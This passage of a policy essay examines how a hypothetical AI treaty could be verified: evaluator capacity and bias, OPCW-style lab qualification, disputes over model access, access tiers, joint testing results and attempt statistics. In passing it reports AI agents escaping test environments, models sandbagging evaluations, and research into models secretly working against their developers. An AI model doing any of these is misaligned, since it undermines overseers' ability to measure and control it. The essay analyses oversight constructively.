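Other members have less. Australia's institute has $29.9 million (presumably in Australian dollars) over four years, or about $7.5 million a year. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record.

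Most of these bodies also lack legal authority over developers. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers. According to Transformer, nobody in the US government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Australia's institute is advisory. The head of South Korea's institute described it as a "sherpa" and not a regulator, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The main exception is the EU AI Office, which helps administer the EU's AI Act, a binding law.

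### Who ran the joint tests

The Network's joint exercises are better evidence of what members can do than their budgets are. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three published exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025. (Sumaya Nur Adan also led the 2024 proposal for tiers.) The paper distinguishes design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test depends on.

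| Institute | Running the models | Designing the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | In all three exercises | Led all three |
| Japan and the United States | In one exercise each | Led that exercise, alone or with others |
| Australia | In two exercises | New parts for both |
| France | In one exercise | New parts for two |
| South Korea | In one exercise | New parts for the same one |
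| EU AI Office | In one exercise | No new parts recorded |
| Kenya | None recorded | New parts for one |
| Canada | None recorded | No new parts recorded |

In practice, the network's members fall into tiers, though they never voted to create them. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

Kenya's part grew over time. In the February 2025 exercise, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, while Singapore ran the tests on its own platform and wrote the marking guide. In July 2025, Kenya's staff designed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools a model would need to attempt them. They also translated test data and helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests. The published report credits them as co-authors. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's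 framework. The records don't show that Kenya could have started another run or repeated the evaluation on its own.

The automated scorers in that exercise disagreed with human markers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring tools.

Poverty does not fully explain this, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. The reports may be incomplete, and they do not show whether either country wanted to run models. Adan and colleagues compared Kenya's role with other African evaluation projects and found that control over design alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Two projects reached high independence, one of them with about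 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. A country can therefore start with small tests, although testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities would take far more computing.

For a party to an AI agreement, being able to repeat a test matters more than getting credit for helping with one. If Singapore reported that another country's model had passed a test and Kenya's government doubted the result, having contributed some of the tasks would not help Kenya check it. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise, which would give more members practice at running tests.

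### Testers with a national interest

Even a skilled tester may have a stake in the result. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions and presents its participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". This follows from its 2025 mandate. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and assess "adversary" AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence.

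None of this shows that CAISI's staff distort their measurements. Transformer reports that they are widely thought to be among the strongest technical people in Washington. But a biased evaluator could favor domestic models without falsifying anything. If the hypothetical clause with the 10% limit on successful simulated attacks left the test settings open, an evaluator could give a domestic model two hours per attempt and report 8%, then give a foreign rival's model ten hours and report 14%. Both numbers would be accurate, and the other parties would have to look at the settings to see the problem.

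They can only do that if the evaluator publishes, and CAISI stopped releasing its model assessments in June 2026 on the administration's orders, according to Transformer. Two months earlier, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A White House official said the purpose was better coordination. Critics told the Associated Press that political leaders might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but another government deciding whether to believe CAISI's results would probably care more about the risk of altered or muted findings.

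The UK has a milder version of the problem. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These links help the institute influence British policy, but they would also give China a good reason to deny it access to a Chinese developer's unreleased model.

### The case for states without frontier laboratories

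One response is to give the work to countries with no frontier developers. *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a country with such developers could go easy on them or use an inspection to learn a competitor's methods. Australia has no frontier models, so it has no developer of its own to favour and little use for other developers' secrets. It also has experience with arms control. It took the draft nuclear test-ban treaty to the UN General Assembly in 1996 after negotiations stalled, and it hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

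The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see a US ally as neutral. That is a big concession, because an agreement to limit frontier AI would need China and the United States more than anyone else. The test-ban comparison is also less helpful than it looks, because an AI evaluator makes judgements throughout a test. The treaty's monitoring stations work to common technical standards and send their data to an international centre, so other states do not have to rely on the host's judgement.

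The other objection is that such countries lack the expertise and the access. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned in 2024 that new members might have less technical capacity and weaker cybersecurity. The objection about expertise seems to me the weaker of the two. Britain is close to a counterexample. Its developers released only one notable model in 2025, against 59 from the United States, according to Stanford University figures that Lee and Hedlin quote. Yet it has the best-funded evaluation body for which figures are available here, and companies credit that body with finding flaws in their models. Australia ran models in two of the joint exercises. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement under which Australia's institute can also learn from UK AISI through shared research and possible staff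 exchanges.

Access is harder to secure, because a country without developers depends on foreign companies to grant it. Anthropic has agreed to joint evaluations with Australia's institute, alongside those of the United States, Britain and Japan, but that agreement covers only one company. The European Union has sought access to frontier models for cybersecurity tests, but when Germany decided to create its institute, there was still no official confirmation that either Anthropic or OpenAI had agreed. A country without developers avoids the conflict of interest that comes with testing its own companies, but its testers may still be reluctant to publish results that would embarrass a foreign company whose goodwill they need.

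### How chemical weapons inspectors choose laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many of the laboratories that can identify traces of a nerve agent belong to governments, often to their defence ministries. The OPCW examines each laboratory's skill instead of looking for neutral ones, and it never relies on a single laboratory to analyse samples that leave the inspection site.

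A laboratory that wants to become a "designated laboratory" needs independent accreditation of its quality system and good marks in the OPCW's proficiency tests. In each test, the laboratory receives samples, such as soil or water, to which the organisers may have added relevant chemicals. It has fifteen days to identify any it finds and show its evidence. To be designated, it must earn at least two As and a B in three successive tests. A laboratory fails a test if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there.

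To stay designated, laboratories have to take the tests every year, and the OPCW suspends those whose results are no longer good enough. A suspended laboratory gets no inspection samples until it performs well again. The OPCW keeps separate lists for environmental samples and for biomedical ones, such as blood, and in the early 2020s each list had roughly twenty laboratories. American, Russian and Chinese laboratories have all been designated, which would be unlikely if the OPCW chose laboratories for their neutrality.

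When inspectors send samples away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse them. The OPCW splits each sample into portions and sends them out labelled with codes, along with control samples whose contents it knows. If a laboratory gets the controls wrong, its other results become doubtful. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample, so it can check the result itself. A government that wants to reject a finding has to explain why laboratories in different countries independently reached the same answer.

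### What would carry over to AI models

Proficiency tests would carry over well to AI evaluation. Organisers could take an open-weight model, train it to attack one unusual kind of computer network, and prepare a second version without that ability. They would send both to each evaluation body that wanted to qualify. A good evaluator would find the ability in the first model and not report it in the second. Germany could qualify this way without joining the Network, and a founding member could fail. The tests could partly cover the Network's best-practice document, which currently has no test attached to it.

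Suspension and the rule of two laboratories could also work. An agreement might require the party under examination to choose one tester and the party that raised the concern to choose another, both from the qualified list. For the 8% and 14% results, the second tester would at least expose the difference in settings. Testers from two closely allied countries would be less convincing, even if both were excellent.

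Splitting the sample is easier with open-weight models than with chemicals, because the models can be copied exactly and without limit. It is much harder with closed models, because developers are unlikely to send their parameters to two foreign governments. Both testers would probably have to use the developer's own computers, leaving the inspected side in control of the sample, which the OPCW's procedure is designed to prevent. Coding the samples would not hide much, since the developer would know whose model it was and might recognise the testers' questions.

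The biggest difference from chemistry is that agreement between testers can prove less. Chemists can compare an unknown substance with reference data for a known one, but evaluators have no reference for everything a model can do. If two good teams both get a model to complete the simulated attack, the model has that ability, but if both fail, they may have missed the same technique, especially if they learned their methods from the same guide. Qualification tests would reduce this risk but would need constant revision, because an evaluator who could bring out the full ability of last year's models might not manage it with this year's.

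Someone would also have to set and grade the qualifying exam for testers. The OPCW can do this because its member states gave it the job in a treaty. The Network's coordinator is the British government, and China, or even the current US administration, would probably not let Britain decide whether their testers are good enough.

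## How evaluators get access to models

Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluation body can pass every qualifying test and still have nothing to examine. Evaluators can get access if the developer agrees, if the law compels the developer, or if the developer's home government permits it, and they may need more than one of these. For example, UK AISI had long-standing agreements with American developers, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of them to withhold their new models from the institute.

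### Agreements with developers

Most pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before its public release) comes from voluntary agreements. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and has renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI says it has carried out more than 40 evaluations, but outsiders can't judge how thorough the unpublished ones were.

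Other bodies also negotiate company by company, as Australia did in its memorandum with Anthropic. UK AISI has voluntary agreements with several major developers and, until last autumn, usually got what it asked for. In June, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

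Voluntary access can go well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American bodies details of how their safeguards work, including known weaknesses. UK AISI recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

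The developer decides which models to submit and for how long. In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. UK AISI had no power to insist on more time. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that giving it that power would require legislation.

Developers may also give these evaluators generous access partly because the evaluators have no power over them. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) assured companies that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the European Union's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An evaluation body that took on verification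 would have the same problem. Its report could find the developer's own country in breach of a treaty, so the developer would have good reason to offer less access than before.

### The European Union's legal powers

The European Commission depends much less on goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from developers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also have independent experts do the evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

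The AI Office used its power to request information within weeks of gaining it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

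On 11 September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments in several incidents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. It had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and its AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. But the Commission does not appear to have carried out an Article 92 evaluation yet. As of Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, it had only asked for information in the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic and had found no breach.

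It is also unclear how early the Commission can step in. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx cites experts who doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents, which happened during internal tests. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test environment and affected the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission could examine a model once it was on sale but might struggle to demand access earlier.

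An international agreement could borrow a lot from this system. The legal basis is public, the power applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and a developer that refuses can lose money. However, the Commission has these powers to enforce EU law, and it would probably need a new legal basis to use them to check whether the United States or China was keeping a treaty. A developer could also avoid them by keeping its model out of the European market, even if that model might matter a great deal to the EU's security.

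### Permission from the developer's government

A government can block foreign access to models developed in its country. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US commerce secretary ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. The restrictions were temporary, but a similar order could stop any foreign evaluation body from testing an American model, even if the developer had agreed to the testing.

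US restrictions on foreign access could also conflict with European law. If the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing a model that was on sale in Europe, and the European Commission demanded to evaluate it, the developer would have to disobey one of them. It would probably obey the US government, because its staff and computers are in the United States, and withdraw the model from Europe.

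A White House executive order published ten days before the June directive provides for the US government to preview certain models, on a voluntary basis, before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's powers, whose legal basis is public. In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and organisations on the left and right wrote to ask for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

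### The dispute over UK AISI's access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

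UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the MP Liam Byrne, who leads the Commons committee on business and trade, that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had withheld the model, and according to Bloomberg it gave UK AISI no explanation either.

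On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

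A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. The British government publicly neither confirmed nor denied the request, saying only that UK AISI was continuing to work closely with the US government and both companies. The evidence for the request is good because an official on each side described it, though both did so anonymously.

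It is less clear which models the request affected. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released two days before Politico's story. Some accounts also treat the request as the reason UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states this as fact. That is plausible, especially if the policy was as long-standing as the US official said. But Anthropic had withheld the model more than three weeks before the request became public, and no official has confirmed the connection on the record.

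News of the reversal also came from a newspaper, the Telegraph, which reported on Sunday 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Rozen, who was reporting for Reuters that day. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Narayan said in a speech the next day that the UK had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to bring ministers and technology executives together.

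"Retain" was a careful choice of word, since ministers have never confirmed that UK AISI lost access more widely. Narayan confirmed that its scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). But Google was not one of the companies in Politico's report, so his statement does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed sharing. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra made public in December are better evidence, at least for OpenAI, but they don't show whether UK AISI had that model before its release or whether it ever got Mythos 5.1.

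Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. This figure is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so the actual interruption may have been longer. Narayan would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What withdrawal would mean for verification

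Neither the White House nor the companies broke an international agreement in September, because none gave Britain a right to test. But suppose the hypothetical clause on simulated network attacks were in force, and UK AISI were one of the bodies testing American models. Washington could ask a developer to hold back a new model for a few weeks while American agencies secured their own systems. The request might be sincere, but British officials would see the same delay if the model had failed a private American test and Washington wanted time to decide what to do. A party that can withdraw access can therefore limit what others learn about its models without falsifying any result.

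Selective access creates a related problem. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but not Mythos 5.1. If developers or their governments choose which models evaluators see, the published results may look better than a full set would, even if each report is accurate. To spot missing tests, a verifier would at least need a complete list of the models the agreement covers.

Mythos 5.1 might not have been on that list, because the clause covers only general release and Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners. The United States could therefore have argued that the clause gave foreign evaluators no right to access it. To avoid this, negotiators would have to give evaluators access to models above some level of ability, even if developers did not intend to sell them to the public. Governments would resist that because these models have the most military and intelligence value.

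A treaty could also change who loses from delays in testing. In September, the companies could release their models on schedule while UK AISI waited. If an agreement prohibited general release until qualified testers had worked on the model for a fixed number of days, a government that held up testing would also hold up its own company's product. This would not help with models that a developer does not release, but it would give commercial developers a reason to press their own government to let testers in quickly.

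### Three dimensions of access

An agreement that promised "access" without defining it would invite disputes over what evaluators were entitled to. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already has this problem, because it requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that separates access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the evaluation.

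Evaluators can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model, in order of increasing depth. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals. They may still get more than a customer does, such as a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to turn off the filters around the model, and a view of the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's internal calculations, including the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluators' own examples. With white-box access, evaluators can see and change the model's internal states and control in more detail how further training alters it.

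The information category covers the training data, how the developer sets up the released product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For example, an evaluator who knows that the developer's staff got much higher scores will suspect that the outside test was too weak. The taxonomy grades disclosure of each kind of information as minimal, substantial or comprehensive.

Evaluators need enough time with a model because they often have to repair their tools or write new tests when it behaves unexpectedly. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems.

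They then combine the dimensions into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial in most areas | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
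| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Very large advances, or releases that depend on the result |

The researchers meant the levels to match standards in the EU code as they interpret it, but the text allows other interpretations. They relied on public information, so some developers may have given more access than the paper records. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. As far as they could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, and most of the evidence for those methods comes from open-weight models.

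Deeper access is also risky for the developer. Evaluators can use the probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and what they learn about its safeguards could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with technical controls, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements. That seems reasonable for a private evaluator that needs the company's business. A non-disclosure agreement would do much less to reassure an American company about evaluators who work for the Chinese government, so verification would depend more on technical controls.

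### What the hypothetical clause would require

Applying Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy to the clause on simulated attacks shows that evaluators usually need less access to find evidence of a violation than to find evidence of compliance, although the taxonomy was not written for treaties.

| Claim | Access needed to prove it | Access needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model exceeds the 10% limit | AL1, with safeguards off | AL2, or AL3 if the model may be hiding its ability |
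| Attackers can get past the safeguards | A customer account after release; AL1 before it | AL2, and preferably AL3 |
| The release is general | None; sales terms and customer records | The same |
| The party allowed the release | None; laws and official decisions | The same |

If a model completes the attack in 30 out of 100 fair attempts, the evaluators don't need to know what is happening inside it. If it succeeds in only 4, they have to consider whether better elicitation would have raised the figure. Fine-tuning, available from AL2 upward, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The model might also be underperforming deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. Studies of open-weight models suggest that white-box access is the most useful kind for detecting this.

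Similarly, if every attack on a model's safeguards has failed, evaluators would want to see how the filters respond to each attempt (AL2) and perhaps the exact thresholds at which they block a request (AL3).

The time allowed could matter more than the depth of access for this clause. In UK AISI's tests on another simulated network, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra, Help Net Security reports. If attempts at the 32-step attack took as long as GPT-6 Astra's median, 100 of them would take 4,260 hours in total. Twenty business days is four weeks, or 672 hours around the clock, so evaluators would have to run at least seven attempts in parallel. With only one week, they would need 26. The cost would be manageable, at about $43,000 for 100 runs at the median price. But the developer would have to allow that many simultaneous runs, and Charnock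 and colleagues warn that usage limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

None of the access levels lets evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public will get. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change considerably in the last 20 business days before release, so a longer testing period allows more thorough tests but can also leave the results out of date.

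### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators deeper access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company for an extended period, and called for other frontier companies to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

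OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

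Depending on the evaluation, the outside evaluators may get access to intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. Some of this access goes beyond even AL3. Someone who works inside a company for months may also learn of training runs and models that the company has not declared to anyone else. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, with reports still to come.

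The pledges give this access to private organisations rather than national evaluation bodies, and OpenAI chose the four organisations itself. OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord. For another government to rely on embedded evaluators, the agreement would have to let the parties help choose them, protect them from dismissal over unwelcome findings, and guarantee that they could report those findings outside the company. OpenAI plans public reporting, but Goodfire's "primary audience" will be OpenAI's own researchers.

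## How much a test result proves

Evaluators with access to a model can run the test that an agreement specifies, but a result good enough for a research paper may be too weak to support an accusation. A later paper can correct an overstated score, whereas a state wrongly accused of breaking a treaty may retaliate or leave, and the other parties will be slower to believe the next accusation.

The accused state would also look much harder for mistakes than a peer reviewer would. It could object that the test measured the wrong thing, that nobody else gets the same result, or that the result could be luck. If a tester has cleared a model, other parties might object that the elicitation was too weak to bring out what the model can do.

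In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on the kind of systems that control industrial equipment. The model failed, but it got stuck in a part of the simulation that consisted of ordinary IT systems. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledged that the failure therefore did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial controls. Researchers could report this as a caveat, but a government that had cited the failure as proof of compliance would have had to withdraw its claim.

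### What the joint tests found

The best evidence on whether institutes in different countries can produce comparable results comes from the Network's two joint exercises of 2025, which members published as papers in January 2026. Both papers list participants from all ten members except the US body, although the second exercise used test software that the US body had written.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. A third model marked each answer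 as acceptable or unacceptable, and staff at the institutes then marked the answers too.

In six of the ten languages, the judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers. Japanese had the highest rate, 18.9%. For verification, the direction of the disagreement matters more than its size. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human markers found 81 unacceptable. The judge accepted 40 of those and rejected none that the humans had accepted. An institute that relied on the judge would therefore have reported a failure rate of about 10%, while one that relied on human markers would have reported about 20%. The disagreement usually arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway.

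Human markers are not a perfect standard either. The Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one changed their mind on seeing the same answers again. Japan's markers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have increased their agreement with it. National law also made a difference. The Canadian team noticed that a prompt meant to test for copyright violations no longer did so, because the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada. Evaluators would constantly face this sort of question with a treaty clause about "assisting crime", but mostly not with one about completing a simulated attack.

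When a model's answers in English and another language got different marks, the answers differed in content more than 80% of the time, so inconsistent marking was not the main cause. Repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar results, although the published figures come from a single run in each language.

The second exercise tested AI agents, which are harder to mark because the marker has to follow every action as well as the final answer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. One judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused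 to ask the user a question. The human markers failed these agents for starting the task, but some of the judges passed them because they had not finished it.

The institutes sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm, for instance when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. The tests also included so few tasks that a gap of two percentage points between two models came to about three tasks, which is far too few to say that one model was safer.

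The UK led the other strand, on hacking, which is closer to the hypothetical clause on simulated network attacks. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models on two benchmarks, Cybench with 40 tasks and InterCode with 79. They agreed to start with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each institute then changed one setting at a time to see how much it affected the results.

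The choice of benchmark mattered most, with both models doing far worse on Cybench. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's score but not the other's. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. One model solved 45 of InterCode's 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the second model did the same with 39. Two institutes that each gave the same model one attempt per task could therefore get quite different lists of the tasks it can solve.

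Seah and colleagues found that running ten attempts per task instead of five only slightly reduced the uncertainty in the overall success rate. This finding is useful for institutes with small budgets, but it applies to an average over dozens of tasks. A clause that sets a limit on one task, as the hypothetical one does, needs many more attempts at that task.

In earlier tests, extra tokens stopped helping before the models had used one million, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. Treaty drafters with this evidence could reasonably have fixed the budget at 2.5 million. By April 2026 that would have been far too low, since Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and UK AISI expected it to improve further with more. An agreement would need some way to update its test settings without renegotiating the whole text.

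### What the best-practice document settles

*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses several of these problems and underlies UK AISI's four-part account of testing. The network's members advise evaluators to explain why their tasks measure what they want to know, run each task several times, report the uncertainty in their results, and check automated judges against human markers on a representative sample. They also advise recording the model version, the provider and every relevant setting with the logs, so that others could repeat the work.

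Members' most specific advice is about elicitation. Testers who keep adjusting their prompts until a model does well on certain tasks may end up with prompts that suit only those tasks, so members recommend dividing a benchmark into three separate parts. Testers explore with two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and report the result on the remaining 20% to 30%, which they don't look at while tuning. These rules of thumb fit large benchmarks better than small ones. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score. The hypothetical clause specifies a single simulated network, which leaves nothing to divide, so testers would need a separate practice network of similar difficulty.

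For verification, the document's omissions matter more than its contents. It covers automated tests of models, mostly tests of capability. It excludes the testing of safeguards, the interpretation of results, and tests of agents, although the members think many of the practices also apply to agents. The clause needs all three, because the 32-step attack is a task for an agent, the exception depends on safeguards, and somebody must interpret the numbers to reach a finding. The exclusions make sense in a guide for organisations new to testing, but a treaty would need to include more than the phrase "in accordance with the Network's best practice".

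Members also left open which steps evaluators should prioritize when they lack the resources to do them all, and whether versions of a test that take fewer resources count as good practice. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members had not settled how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. A model on sale with its safeguards switched on is one such system.

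*Best Practice* recommends that evaluators always score different models in the same way, but it lets them vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. This is sensible because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Under a treaty, however, that freedom would leave room for national bias and probably cause arguments. Fixing every setting would reduce the risk of bias, but developers could then prepare for the known test, and some models would look weaker than they are.

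Negotiators could compromise by fixing the resources (tokens, hours and number of attempts) and leaving the prompts to the testers, who would have to disclose them to the other parties. Any party that suspected unequal effort could then try the same prompts on other models. More skilled testers would still get higher scores, which is another reason to make testers qualify first.

### How many attempts are enough

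Even with perfect settings, a model that succeeds in some attempts and fails in others leaves room for luck. Suppose testers make 29 independent attempts at the simulated attack and accept a 5% risk of error in either direction. If a model would succeed in exactly 10% of attempts in the long run, its chance of failing 29 times in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

or just under 5%. For a model with a higher success rate, the chance is smaller still. No success in 29 attempts therefore supports the claim that the true rate is below 10%. With 28 attempts the figure would be 5.2%, which narrowly misses the standard.

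The test for a breach works in the other direction. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would succeed six or more times in 29 attempts about 6.4% of the time, and seven or more times about 2.2% of the time. Seven successes or more therefore support a breach of the 10% limit, while anything from one to six supports neither conclusion. The same calculation for other numbers of attempts gives these thresholds:

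| Attempts | Successes that support a rate below 10% | Successes that support neither | Successes that support a rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None possible | 0 to 3 | 4 or more |
| 29 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
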